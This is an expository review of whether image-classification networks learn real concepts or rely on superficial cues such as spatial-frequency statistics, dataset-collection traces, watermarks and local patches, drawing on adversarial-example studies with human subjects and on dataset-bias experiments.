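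The intended task determines which cues are superficial. People who label pictures of ships would also call a ship in dry dock a ship, but not an empty stretch of sea. Their answers follow from what "ship" means, and they would largely agree on them before any network was trained. The network has no access to this meaning, which explains why it might learn to rely on water but does not make water part of a ship.

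An example from Bell and Wang challenges this reply. They discuss a picture from ImageNet's "tench" class that shows an angler holding the fish. The angler is irrelevant only because ImageNet has no label for "angler" or "person". The same dataset can therefore be used to test two different tasks. An angler's hands are a good cue for predicting ImageNet's labels, which is what test accuracy measures, but a superficial cue for recognising fish. The inference from test accuracy to concepts concerns recognising fish, so its defenders cannot answer the difficulty by treating the task as label prediction.

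The reply works better for the definition criterion than for the recognition criterion. Bell and Wang point out that visual perception differs between cultures, and that developers often want a system to outperform people. If a disease causes a pattern in a scan that no doctor can see, people do not need that pattern to recognise the disease, but a network that uses it is not relying on an accident of the dataset.

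When a texture partly defines a class, as stripes do for zebras under any reasonable reading of the label, the intended task no longer settles whether the texture is a superficial cue. A rule that uses only that texture can still be wrong for the task. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label "elephant". They regard texture as an important attribute of an object, but only one of many, and locate the error in treating it as the whole definition. A rule that labels any striped surface "zebra" makes this error and will mislabel striped clothes and sofas. The label "zebra" doesn't specify how much else a network must use before it counts as having the concept.

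In some fields, classifiers have little besides texture to use. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examines images such as microscopic tissue scans and textile samples, where shape is ill-defined or irrelevant and the class depends on fine patterns repeated across the whole image. The networks in that study relied on coarse variation, even though finer detail predicted the class better. The coarse variation was therefore the shortcut, and the networks should have learned the fine texture, which might be considered superficial in a photograph of a cat.

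## What it would mean to have learned the concept

A network that labels every striped surface "zebra" has not learned the concept of a zebra, but it is harder to say what would count as learning it. People who disagree about whether networks learn concepts often have different standards in mind, and a network can meet one and fail another.

### Sorting, robustness and understanding

The sorting standard is the least demanding. It requires only that the network label images from one source correctly, by any method. The blue-edge rule, which is 98% accurate on ships and trucks, very nearly meets it.

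The robustness standard requires correct labels under every change that leaves the category the same to a person. A ship is still a ship in fog, in black and white, or in dry dock, but the blue-edge rule fails when the ship is out of the water. If *T* is the set of all such category-preserving changes, a classifier *f* meets the standard when *f*(*t*(*x*)) = *y* for every image *x* with label *y* and every *t* in *T*.

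The understanding standard requires a grasp of the category itself, including the parts its members have, how those parts relate and what follows from being a member. Someone who understands what a ship is knows that it has a hull, that the deck is above the hull, and that a large enough hole will sink it.

A test score on held-out images shows only how closely a network meets the sorting standard. "Semantic understanding" refers to the understanding standard, and Jo and Bengio's "high level abstractions" and "semantic concepts" can naturally be read the same way. In *A neural network walks into a lab*, Ma and Peters (2020) come close to the robustness standard. They complain that "superhuman" sometimes describes rather narrow performance, and suggest reserving the word for networks that also do well on tasks and images that people consider similar to those in training.

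Understanding does not guarantee robustness. A sailor with poor eyesight may know everything about ships and still mislabel a blurred photograph of one.

### Jo and Bengio's test

To find out whether networks depend on surface statistics, Jo and Bengio proposed altering every image in a dataset *X* by some fixed method *F*, which produces a second dataset *X*′ with the same labels. They set three requirements for *F*:

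- People can recognise the objects in the altered images almost exactly as well as in the originals.
- The altered images have qualitatively different statistics.
- A network trained on one version shows a non-trivial shift gap between the two test sets.

The first requirement ensures that the concepts stay the same, and the second ensures that the cues change. A network that used only the concepts should score about equally well on both test sets. If a network's accuracy falls, it must have depended on something that the alteration removed or disturbed. The filters chosen for *F* delete some of the spatial frequencies in a picture.

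A fall in accuracy is direct evidence that a classifier fails the robustness standard, because the standard requires it to withstand every harmless change. But this evidence depends on the change being harmless. Jo and Bengio support that claim with sample pictures, in which the objects are easy to recognise, but they report no experiment with people.

Jo and Bengio's third requirement, that the filter must lower the network's accuracy, is odd because the experiment should be testing whether it does. If accuracy stayed the same, they would conclude that the filter was a poor choice, not that the network had learned the concept. This makes sense in a search for weaknesses, where one success is enough, but it means that no network can pass the test. When training on ordinary and filtered images together shrank the shift gap on CIFAR-10 to about two points, they thought it far more likely that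 the network had learned "a superficial robustness" than higher-level features, and suspected that some other alteration would open a new gap.

Classifying images correctly after one kind of alteration does not show that a network would do so after every kind. Even success on all of them would not establish understanding. A network that could find the outline of a hull in any light, against any background and through any filter would meet the robustness standard for ships. But it could only answer with one of the ten names on its list, and those answers could not show whether it connects "ship" with cargo, engines or sinking. Testing that would require different questions, which a classifier has no means of answering.

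### Whether adversarial examples show a missing concept

Jo and Bengio began from the claim that networks' sensitivity to adversarial examples shows they have not captured the abstractions in a dataset. This holds only if anyone who had the concept would not be swayed by adversarial changes. People appear to confirm this, since they easily label the altered pictures correctly. Several experiments have since tested whether people really are unaffected.

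*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake. The changes need not be invisible, and the resulting answer need not be one that people would reject, since otherwise nobody could make an adversarial example for people. The researchers counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people gave the original picture, assuming that the changes were too small to alter what the picture showed.

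They then showed 38 people photographs from ImageNet of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and the viewer pressed one of two buttons to say which of the pair it was. The researchers had altered some photographs so that ten convolutional networks would choose the wrong option. They changed the intensity of pixels by up to 32 steps out of 255, which people could notice but which would not mislead someone with time to look. To make the changes more likely to fool people, they added a layer to the networks that imitated how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. As a control, they flipped the same pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern had almost no effect on networks.

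Most people were less accurate on the altered photographs than on the controls: 22 of 35 people for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the targeted answer more often than chance with all three pairs, which a loss of picture quality alone could not explain.

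The effect was small. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants. They report that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the controls. They also ran the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, with 50 other people, and still found error rates of 13.5% on the altered photographs and 8.9% on the controls. They concede that some of the original effect may therefore have come from changes that hid important parts of the animal.

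Elsayed and colleagues' participants knew what cats and dogs were, yet changes designed to fool networks misled some of them. So a mistake on an adversarial example does not prove that the concept is missing. A defender of the premise can reply that a glance of a fifteenth of a second tests eyesight more than knowledge, and that people generally see what the picture shows once they have time. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why time helps. Feedback connections in the brain, which their networks lacked, may make people more resistant. Or people with more time may be just as vulnerable to other kinds of changes, which can't be found by attacking networks without such connections.

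### People with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in three further experiments, each with almost 400 people. They displayed two altered versions of one photograph side by side until the viewer chose between them. In the most telling experiment, one version of an omelette photograph, for example, was altered to make networks classify it as a cat and the other as a truck. People had to pick the version that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and more like a truck in others. Their choices changed with the question, so they were not simply picking the sharper or less distorted picture.

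People chose the version that the alteration favoured in 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. A network that was not used to design the alterations chose the favoured version in 85.3% of trials. Inattentive participants would bring the human figure closer to 50%, but the researchers consider this a minor factor.

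Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks agree because both are sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, patterns more complex than brightness or contrast. People also have concepts, so a learner can use such patterns and still have the concept. People and networks differ in how much weight they give the patterns. The patterns tip people's choices when the main content of the pictures leaves the answer open, as when neither of two omelettes is a cat, but they can override the main content in a network. When people had to label single altered pictures, they made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 steps.

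### Guessing what the network saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019) challenge the premise in a different way in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They asked whether people could work out what a network had mistaken a picture for, rather than trying to mislead people. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. Five used patterns that an algorithm had evolved until a network confidently gave them a familiar name, such as "bagel" for a round golden blob. In most of the experiments people had to guess the machine's answer, but in one they had to say what the picture was.

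Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the network on average.

| Images | Choice | People above chance, according to Zhou and Firestone | Average agreement, according to Dujmović and colleagues | Chance |
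|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 evolved patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Same patterns | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Same patterns | Network's label among 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Same patterns | "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 8 patterns like television static | Which pattern fits the label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered handwritten digits | One of nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
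| 22 photographs with a patch of noise | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 106 computer-generated objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The percentages of people above chance are so high partly because the threshold was low. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the network on one image on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it on two or more, plus half of those who matched it on exactly one. If every participant guessed at random, 26.4% would match it at least twice and 37.2% exactly once, so the method would give 26.4 + 18.6 = 45% agreement. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on half of the images.

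Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were guessing from colours and simple shapes. The network labelled one pattern, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". When people chose between the network's label and three random ones, they agreed with the network 49.8% of the time across ten such patterns. The researchers then used alternatives that seemed to fit each pattern, such as a lighter, a missile and a table lamp for the curve, and agreement fell to 28.5%, where chance is 25%. Some fall was expected from this design, but the network's 1,000 labels included the same alternatives and it was still more than 99% confident in "volcano". The curve seems to have helped people rule out some labels without leading them to a single category, as it did the network.

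Two of Zhou and Firestone's points against the premise do not depend on the disputed percentages. A person can see that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for a dog, but a classifier can't make this distinction because it has to choose a name from its list. Its answer "bagel" therefore doesn't prove that it would still call the blob a bagel if it could answer "none of these".

Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in the well-known altered picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon". They note that such alterations are often smaller than one step of pixel intensity, so a monitor cannot display them. People resist these changes because of the limits of screens and eyesight, so their resistance is not evidence about their concepts. Dujmović and colleagues reply that weak eyesight cannot be the main reason people and networks differ, because networks also make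 mistakes after changes to a picture's colours or an object's pose that people plainly see and ignore.

Those visible cases are the better evidence. They show networks failing the robustness standard on changes that people notice but disregard, and to use them we don't have to assume, wrongly, that people are immune to adversarial changes. Whether the failures also count against understanding depends on why the networks fail.

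### Performance and competence

Psychologists face a similar problem with infants and animals, which cannot explain what they know. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, proposes borrowing their solution, the distinction between competence and performance that Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

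When psychologists show babies an object that seems to float without support, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect it to fall, which suggests that they drop their toys because of poor motor control rather than ignorance of gravity. Testing an ability in a way that avoids such physical limits can also confirm that it is missing. A chimpanzee's vocal tract might prevent it from speaking English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

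Firestone recommends comparisons that place human-like limits on machines, place machine-like limits on people, or adapt the task to each. In the experiments on adversarial examples, Elsayed and colleagues took the first approach by blurring the networks' input as the eye would, and Zhou and Firestone took the second by making people choose from a fixed list.

This defence of networks could become too easy, because someone can always blame a failure on an unnamed limit. Researchers studying infants avoided this by naming the limit, removing it and finding the ability already there. Jo and Bengio trained networks on both ordinary and filtered images. Their results show that a network can learn to label filtered images, but not that a network trained only on ordinary images already had the necessary knowledge and could not express it.

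A high score is as ambiguous as a failure, because people and machines can perform alike for different reasons. Firestone calls this the more familiar case, and the argument from shared cues is one version of it. The ambiguity also limits what researchers can infer when a network predicts how people will label new pictures or how brain cells will respond to them. If shape and texture go together in all the pictures, as shape and position did for the stars and moons, a network that uses texture can predict the responses of a system that uses shape.

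In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn about a related mistake, treating a mechanism that is sufficient for a task as if it were necessary. Earlier work had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback connections, but a case study in the paper indicates that they might not. If so, success at such a task would not show whether the system used feedback.

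### Adversarial examples and the riddle of induction

The argument so far depends on the assumption that when a network and a person rely on different patterns, the network has picked the wrong one. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects adversarial examples to an old philosophical problem about what makes one pattern better than another.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to state the problem. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first claim implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. Everyone expects them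 to be green, but the observations alone do not justify that expectation.

A training set of ships and trucks raises the same difficulty if the hull and the blue edge both predict every label. Goodman's answer to his riddle was that people have a long record of successful predictions with "green" and none with "grue". This answer doesn't fit networks well. People have such a record with hulls, but a network starts with none, and the blue edge predicts the labels in its training source just as well as the hull does.

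Buckner argues that adversarial examples should make philosophers re-examine the classic responses to the riddle, and that researchers urgently need a systematic theory of artifacts in deep networks. In science, an artifact is usually a pattern that comes from the method of observation and not from the thing under study. A theory that could identify such patterns would give researchers a reason to reject some of a network's cues without relying on what people can see. Such a reason matters because, on one explanation that Veerabadran and colleagues report, networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples comes from using patterns that predict the label but have no causal connection to it. A network that uses a real regularity that people can't see may still fail the robustness standard, which refers to what people recognise. That failure doesn't by itself show that the network has learned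 nothing about the category.

### The fairness objection

People also fail on some changes to images. They find photographic negatives hard to recognise, for example, but nobody concludes that they lack the concept of a face. Other researchers had already shown that networks do badly on negatives when Jo and Bengio began their work. Jo and Bengio preferred filtering because experiments had shown that people find negatives considerably harder to recognise than the corresponding normal images.

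This version of the objection shows that the robustness standard is too strict, because no person gives the right answer under every change that leaves the category intact. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this kind of error "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of what humans can do. A fairer standard compares how much accuracy people and networks lose. Suppose that people lose 20 points on negative images and a network loses 50. Only 30 points of the network's loss set it apart from people, and the other 20 need no explanation in terms of missing concepts. To apply this standard, researchers have to test people on the same altered images, which some later studies of texture and shape have done.

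The other version of the objection is about experience. Jo and Bengio gave this reason for calling a comparison with people unfair. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has seen 50,000 small still pictures. People may cope with blurred images largely because they have already seen things through fog, through dirty windows or with poor eyesight, rather than because their concepts are of a better kind.

Unequal experience can explain why a network fails, but it does not change what the network has learned. Firestone's example of missing competence is an English speaker who doesn't understand Mandarin. That person may never have had the chance to learn Mandarin, but still doesn't know it. Similarly, a network that fails on filtered pictures does not meet the robustness standard, however narrow its training was.

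The objection is stronger against conclusions about what networks can learn. If a network with narrow experience fails where a person with rich experience succeeds, the cause could be the network's design, training method or training images. Jo and Bengio's hypothesis is about "the current incarnation" of deep networks, which covers all three together. Their test could support that hypothesis without showing that the same design would still rely on surface statistics if its training images were as varied as what people see.

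## Why training and test images share cues

The first step in Jo and Bengio's argument is that any regularity in the collected images appears about equally often in the training and test sets, because the images are split between them at random.

Suppose that 20% of CIFAR-10's 6,000 ship pictures had some peculiarity, such as a blue lower edge or a particular level of compression. A random draw of 1,000 ships for the test set would contain about 200 of these pictures, and almost always between 170 and 230, whether or not anyone had noticed the peculiarity.

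Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested whether a network can tell apart random samples from one source. They drew three random groups of images from YFCC, a collection of 100 million Flickr images, and trained a network to identify which group each image came from. With 10,000 images per group, the network could memorise the right answer for every training image, but it was right on only about 33% of new images, which is no better than guessing. If one group had contained a regularity that the others lacked, the network could have used it to do better than chance on new images.

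ImageNet's organisers gathered the test images separately from the training images, but by the same procedure. Doing this has much the same effect as a random split, though without its statistical guarantee.

The split ensures only that the two sets share whatever cues the pool contains. We need evidence to determine whether real pools contain cues that predict the label. Such cues can come from the scenes in the photographs, or from how people took, selected and processed the photographs.

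### Spatial frequency and the power law

Jo and Bengio's surface statistics concern spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. A pattern of soft stripes that goes from light to dark and back twice across the width of the image has a frequency of two cycles per image. Gradual changes, as in a clear sky, have low frequencies, and fine detail such as fur or gravel has high ones.

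Any digital picture is a sum of striped patterns with different frequencies, directions and strengths. The discrete Fourier transform calculates how much of each pattern the picture contains. For a black-and-white picture *X* that is *H* pixels high and *W* pixels wide, the result for the pattern with *k* cycles across and *l* cycles down is

*F*[*k*, *l*] = (1/√(*HW*)) Σ_*h* Σ_*w* *X*[*h*, *w*] · e^(−2π*i*(*kw*/*W* + *lh*/*H*)),

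where *X*[*h*, *w*] is the brightness of the pixel in row *h* and column *w*. Each result is a complex number, which combines two pieces of information. Its amplitude gives the strength of the pattern, and its phase gives the position of the light stripes. The square of the amplitude is the pattern's power, or energy. The transform loses nothing, so reversing it restores the original picture. For a colour picture, the calculation is repeated for red, green and blue.

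In natural photographs, power falls with frequency in a regular way. Jo and Bengio give the rule as

*P*(*f*) ∝ *A* / *f*^(2−η),

where *f* is the frequency, and *A* and η vary between types of image. Since η is usually small, power falls roughly with the square of frequency. Doubling the frequency divides the power by about four, and a pattern with 16 cycles has about 1/256 of the power of a pattern with one. This fits the way the world looks. Neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface and have similar brightness, so most of the contrast in a picture is between large regions.

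High frequencies matter more in total than these figures suggest, because there are more of them. The number of different patterns close to frequency *f* grows in proportion to *f*, since they lie on a ring with circumference 2π*f*. With η = 0, the total energy between *f* and 2*f* is therefore

∫ (*A*/*f*²) · 2π*f* d*f* = 2π*A* ln 2,

which is the same for every doubling of frequency. A 32-pixel-wide picture from CIFAR-10 has four doublings between 1 and 16 cycles. Frequencies up to 8 cycles cover three of them, so they carry about three quarters of the energy in that range with only about a quarter of the patterns. This is why someone can remove many high frequencies from a photograph and leave its objects recognisable.

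However, energy measures contrast, and a faint pattern can still predict the label. A power law that holds for all photographs can't predict a label by itself, but differences between classes could, such as different values of *A* and η, or more energy in one direction than another. For instance, a picture of the open sea has a strong horizontal edge at the horizon, while a picture of a street of tall buildings has many vertical edges.

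### Predicting scenes and objects from image statistics

Such differences can be large. A 2001 model by Oliva and Torralba sorted pictures into eight types of scene. Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization*, report that it was 86% accurate, compared with 12.5% by chance, using only amplitudes with no information about where anything was in the picture. Adding location raised accuracy only to 92%.

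These statistics may not be superficial for scenes, since openness is arguably part of what makes a place a coast. There is a stronger case for calling them superficial when they are used to predict objects. In *Statistics of Natural Image Categories*, Torralba and Oliva (2003) examined how image statistics relate to scene categories. According to Jo and Bengio, they could also use the statistics to predict whether particular objects were present in a natural scene. Cars are more common in streets than on beaches, so statistics that indicate a street are also evidence of a car. But a street is not part of a car, and the prediction would fail for a car on a beach.

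People may use some of the same information. Loschky and Larson describe an experiment in which briefly showing people a picture helped them categorise a scene 15 to 18 milliseconds faster. The picture helped just as much when researchers kept its amplitudes but randomised its phases, which destroys the arrangement of its parts. Overall, they consider the evidence from experiments with people mixed.

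### Networks that recognise a dataset

Other cues come from the way images are collected. In 2011, Torralba and Efros introduced "Name That Dataset", a game in which a classifier has to identify the dataset an image came from. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) reports that Torralba and Efros used simple image descriptors and 12 well-known datasets, and that their classifier did significantly better than chance. This should have been difficult if all the datasets were unbiased samples of the visual world.

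Liu and He repeated the game with much larger collections that were supposed to be more diverse. They trained a convolutional network on a million images each from YFCC and two web collections, CC and DataComp. It correctly identified the source collection of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance. Twenty people with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to look through labelled training images. A network with only 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4%.

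Liu and He doubted that low-level traces such as compression were mainly responsible. When they blurred all the images, added noise or reduced them to 32 by 32 pixels, networks trained on the altered images still reached between 68% and 81%. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, then trained separate networks on different kinds of information from the same three collections:

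| Information given to the network | Accuracy in naming the dataset |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| High frequencies only | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Low frequencies only | 70.4% |
| One-sentence description of the image | 63.8% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |
| None (guessing) | 33.3% |

The accuracy for average colour comes largely from YFCC, whose images are darker than the others. Zeng and colleagues also found differences in subject matter, such as more outdoor scenes with people in YFCC and more digital graphics in DataComp. They concluded that content is a major reason networks can tell the collections apart.

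Saleknia and Sabokrou disagree. Images in the three collections have different original sizes, and researchers resize them all to 224 by 224 pixels before training. Enlarging a small image leaves different traces from shrinking a large one. To test whether networks use these traces, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated 1,000 abstract textures and showed them to three networks they had trained to identify which dataset an image came from. When the textures were 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a typical size in CC, the networks assigned between 493 and 571 to CC, more than to either other collection. The textures showed no objects or scenes, so the networks must have been responding to something other than content.

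In another experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224, to weaken the traces of its original size. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Shrinking also removes fine detail, which may account for part of the drop.

Their claim that the collections barely differ in content is less convincing. It rests on DINOv2, a pretrained network whose internal features respond mainly to the subject of a picture. They grouped the images by these features without using the dataset labels, and the groups matched the datasets for only 47% of the images. But the images might group by subject, such as people, animals or products, even if the datasets contained very different proportions of each. When they trained a simple classifier on the same features with the dataset labels, it reached 67%. A one-sentence description can hardly contain traces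 of resizing, so the 63.8% that Zeng and colleagues obtained must come mostly from content. The networks seem able to use both content and traces of resizing.

The networks in these experiments identify the dataset an image came from rather than the object it shows. Traces of how a dataset was collected would help a network recognise ships only if the collectors had gathered ship images differently from images of other classes. Torralba and Efros found a related problem with object labels. As Liu and He recount, a model trained to recognise cars in one dataset might do well on held-out images from that dataset but poorly on images from another. Reliance on cues specific to the first dataset would produce this pattern, but so would kinds of car in the second that were absent from the training images.

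### Camera and compression traces

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied the traces that cameras and image processing leave. They examined 47 encoders, networks that convert an image into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. Some came from ordinary classifiers, some had learned from unlabelled images, and some were image-text models such as CLIP.

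Researchers saved ImageNet pictures with six different compression settings and trained a simple classifier to identify the setting from an encoder's output. With the best image-text encoders, it was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. They also tried to identify which of nine manufacturers had made the camera. They covered the central 95% of each image so that the subject of the photograph couldn't be used to infer the camera. Even so, accuracy was above 20% with every image-text encoder and above 30% with some, compared with 11% by chance.

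To find out whether such traces affect how an image is classified, Ramos and colleagues used a method that compares a test image's list of numbers with those of the training images and labels it according to the most similar ones. They processed the training images in several ways:

- When training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one, the traces favoured the right answer.
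- When the wrong classes had the same compression as the test image and the correct class had a different one, the traces favoured a wrong answer.
- When they assigned the compression settings at random, the traces had no connection with the class.

For some encoders, especially image-text models, accuracy changed considerably in the first two conditions. With random compression settings, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all images were compressed the same way. A compression trace therefore matters mainly when it correlates with the label, as it must to be a cue. The first two conditions are extreme because the researchers prepared a separate training set for each test image based on its true class. These conditions show that a trace can change a prediction, but not that it often does so in existing datasets.

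The type of camera had a similar effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. They then tested whether encoders, given one photograph as a query, could find the photograph of the same subject taken with the other camera. Encoders did worse when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the query, because those photographs resembled the query in a way that the correct match did not. One encoder was almost perfect when the rest came from the other type of camera, but fell below 85% when they came from the same type.

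### The tag on the horse pictures

In Pascal VOC, a set of benchmarks with 20 object categories, a fifth of the horse pictures carry a watermark naming their source. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* that models used this watermark to recognise horses. Wang and colleagues also recount the case in their study of ImageNet shortcuts.

The tag is presumably in the dataset because many of the horse pictures came from the same source. If the test pictures come from the same pool, about a fifth of the test horses will have the tag too, and a classifier that responds to it will label them correctly.

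Only a fifth of the horse images have the tag, so a classifier that relied on it alone would miss the other four fifths. Using the tag can raise the share of horses found by at most 20 percentage points, and by less if the classifier would have recognised some of the tagged horses anyway. To score well on horses, the classifier must use other features, which may or may not be superficial.

### A simple model that did well on photographs

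Nine years before Jo and Bengio's paper, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) warned in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* that photographs could make a poor test of object recognition. Their evidence came from a model that should have been bad at the task, because it had no mechanism for recognising an object after a change of position, size or viewing angle. The model imitated the simplest known properties of cells in V1, the first area of the cerebral cortex to process visual signals. It applied 96 filters, each tuned to stripes of one width and direction, to a black-and-white picture and passed the results to a simple classifier.

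They tested it on Caltech101, then a standard benchmark with 102 categories, including one for backgrounds. With 15 training pictures per category, the model classified 61% of the test pictures correctly, and with 30 it reached 67%. Chance was below 1%, and a classifier that used the raw pixels reached 16% to 17%. The simple model matched or beat five leading systems of the time.

Pinto and colleagues then created a test that seemed easier, with only two categories, cars and planes. They used three-dimensional computer models to control how much each object's position, size and angle varied. As the variation increased, the V1 model's accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance for two categories. More training pictures barely helped. At one level of variation, using 1,530 per category instead of 100 raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points.

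This is not a shift gap, because Pinto and colleagues trained the model on the computer-generated pictures before testing it on others of the same kind. The model couldn't learn to recognise objects that varied so much, so its success on Caltech101 did not require this ability. Pinto and colleagues suggest that it succeeded there because backgrounds differ systematically between categories, and because photographers chose how to frame their subjects, so objects did not appear in random positions. They did not measure how much either factor contributed to the score.

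Researchers can use a V1 model to estimate how well a classifier could do on a test set using superficial cues alone. *A High-Throughput Screening Approach* treats the V1 model's score as "a lower bound on the amount of trivial regularity" in the test set, and as a baseline that any promising system should exceed. The score is only a lower bound because a more powerful classifier could find regularities that the V1 model misses.

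### Cues that are present but make no difference

A cue that training and test images share does not necessarily influence a network's answers. Ramos and colleagues found an example in interpolation, the method software uses to calculate new pixels when it resizes an image. They could use the best encoders' output to identify which of four methods had resized an image, with accuracy well above the 25% expected by chance. Yet the interpolation method mostly had no significant effect on the predicted class, even when the researchers matched it to the right or wrong answer.

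The same caution applies to Liu and He's experiments. They trained networks to recognise which dataset an image came from, so training rewarded the networks for learning differences between datasets. A network trained to recognise ships might ignore those differences, either because they do not help with ships or because it learned something else first. To show that a network relies on a cue, researchers have to remove or change the cue and measure the effect on the network's accuracy.

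## Whether shared cues are enough for high test accuracy

A cue can appear in both the training and test images and still be too weak to produce high accuracy. The watermark on the horse pictures, for example, would not be enough by itself. In the second step of their argument, Jo and Bengio claim that cues which are not part of the concept are enough for high accuracy.

To test this, researchers remove the information a person would use to recognise the object, train a network on what remains, and measure its accuracy on new images. High accuracy shows that the remaining information was enough, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. The result supports the second step only if the remaining information is not part of the concept.

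### Small patches in any order

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced a network that cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts, such as the wheels, frame and saddle of a bicycle. The network is called BagNet, after older "bag-of-features" classifiers, which counted small visual patterns in a picture and ignored their positions.

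BagNet is a version of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of its 3-by-3 filters with filters that cover a single position, so that each score it calculates depends on only a small square patch of the image. For every patch, the network calculates how strongly the patch supports each class. It then averages these values over all the patches:

*s*_*c* = (1/*N*) Σ_*i* *e*_*c*(*p*_*i*),

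where *p*_1 to *p*_*N* are the patches and *e*_*c*(*p*) is the evidence for class *c* in patch *p*. The class with the highest average is the answer. Moving the patches around doesn't change the average, and the evidence from one patch is the same whatever the others contain. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a real bicycle.

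BagNets trained on ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, using patches of 17 by 17 pixels (about 0.6% of the picture's area), had the correct class among their top five answers for 80.5% of the validation images. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels (about 2.2%), the figure was 87.6%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9% by the same measure, according to Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*.

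A network can do well on ImageNet without any information about how the parts of an object fit together, which is a large part of what the understanding standard requires. But the patches still contain the parts. When Brendel and Bethge mapped the evidence BagNets used, most of it lay around the shapes of objects or on features such as an animal's eyes and legs. BagNets detected flamingos by their beaks, which are not superficial cues under the definition criterion, and largely ignored some backgrounds, such as the forest behind a deer.

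Other patches fit Jo and Bengio's argument better. The networks often identified a tench by the fingers holding it, and a groom by the place where the suit meets the neck. The experiment doesn't show how much each kind of evidence contributed to the score of 87.6%.

### Frequencies that people can hardly see

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, removed information from ImageNet pictures by frequency instead of position. They applied the Fourier transform to each picture, set all frequencies outside a chosen range to zero, and reversed the transform. Then they trained and tested networks on the filtered pictures.

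A network classified over 30% of pictures correctly from only their lowest frequencies, which made them look like simple blobs of colour. With only high frequencies, a network reached about 50% on pictures that looked almost blank. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would get 0.1% right, and an ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% of unfiltered pictures right with its first answer.

Blobs of colour could help, since a blue area below a grey one suggests a ship. The result for high frequencies is more surprising. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) similarly separates images into frequencies within a chosen radius and those beyond it. It argues that convolutional networks exploit the high frequencies, which could be one reason their generalisation seems unintuitive to people.

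However, the filtered pictures look blank mainly because their contrast is low. High frequencies carry little energy, so Yin and colleagues had to rescale the pixel values to make the pictures visible. The sharp edges of objects are also partly made up of high frequencies. A network can amplify faint differences, so it may have used the outline of a ship's hull, which a person would also recognise with the contrast turned up. The experiment shows that information people can barely see is enough for about 50% accuracy, but some of that information may belong to the concept rather than to superficial cues.

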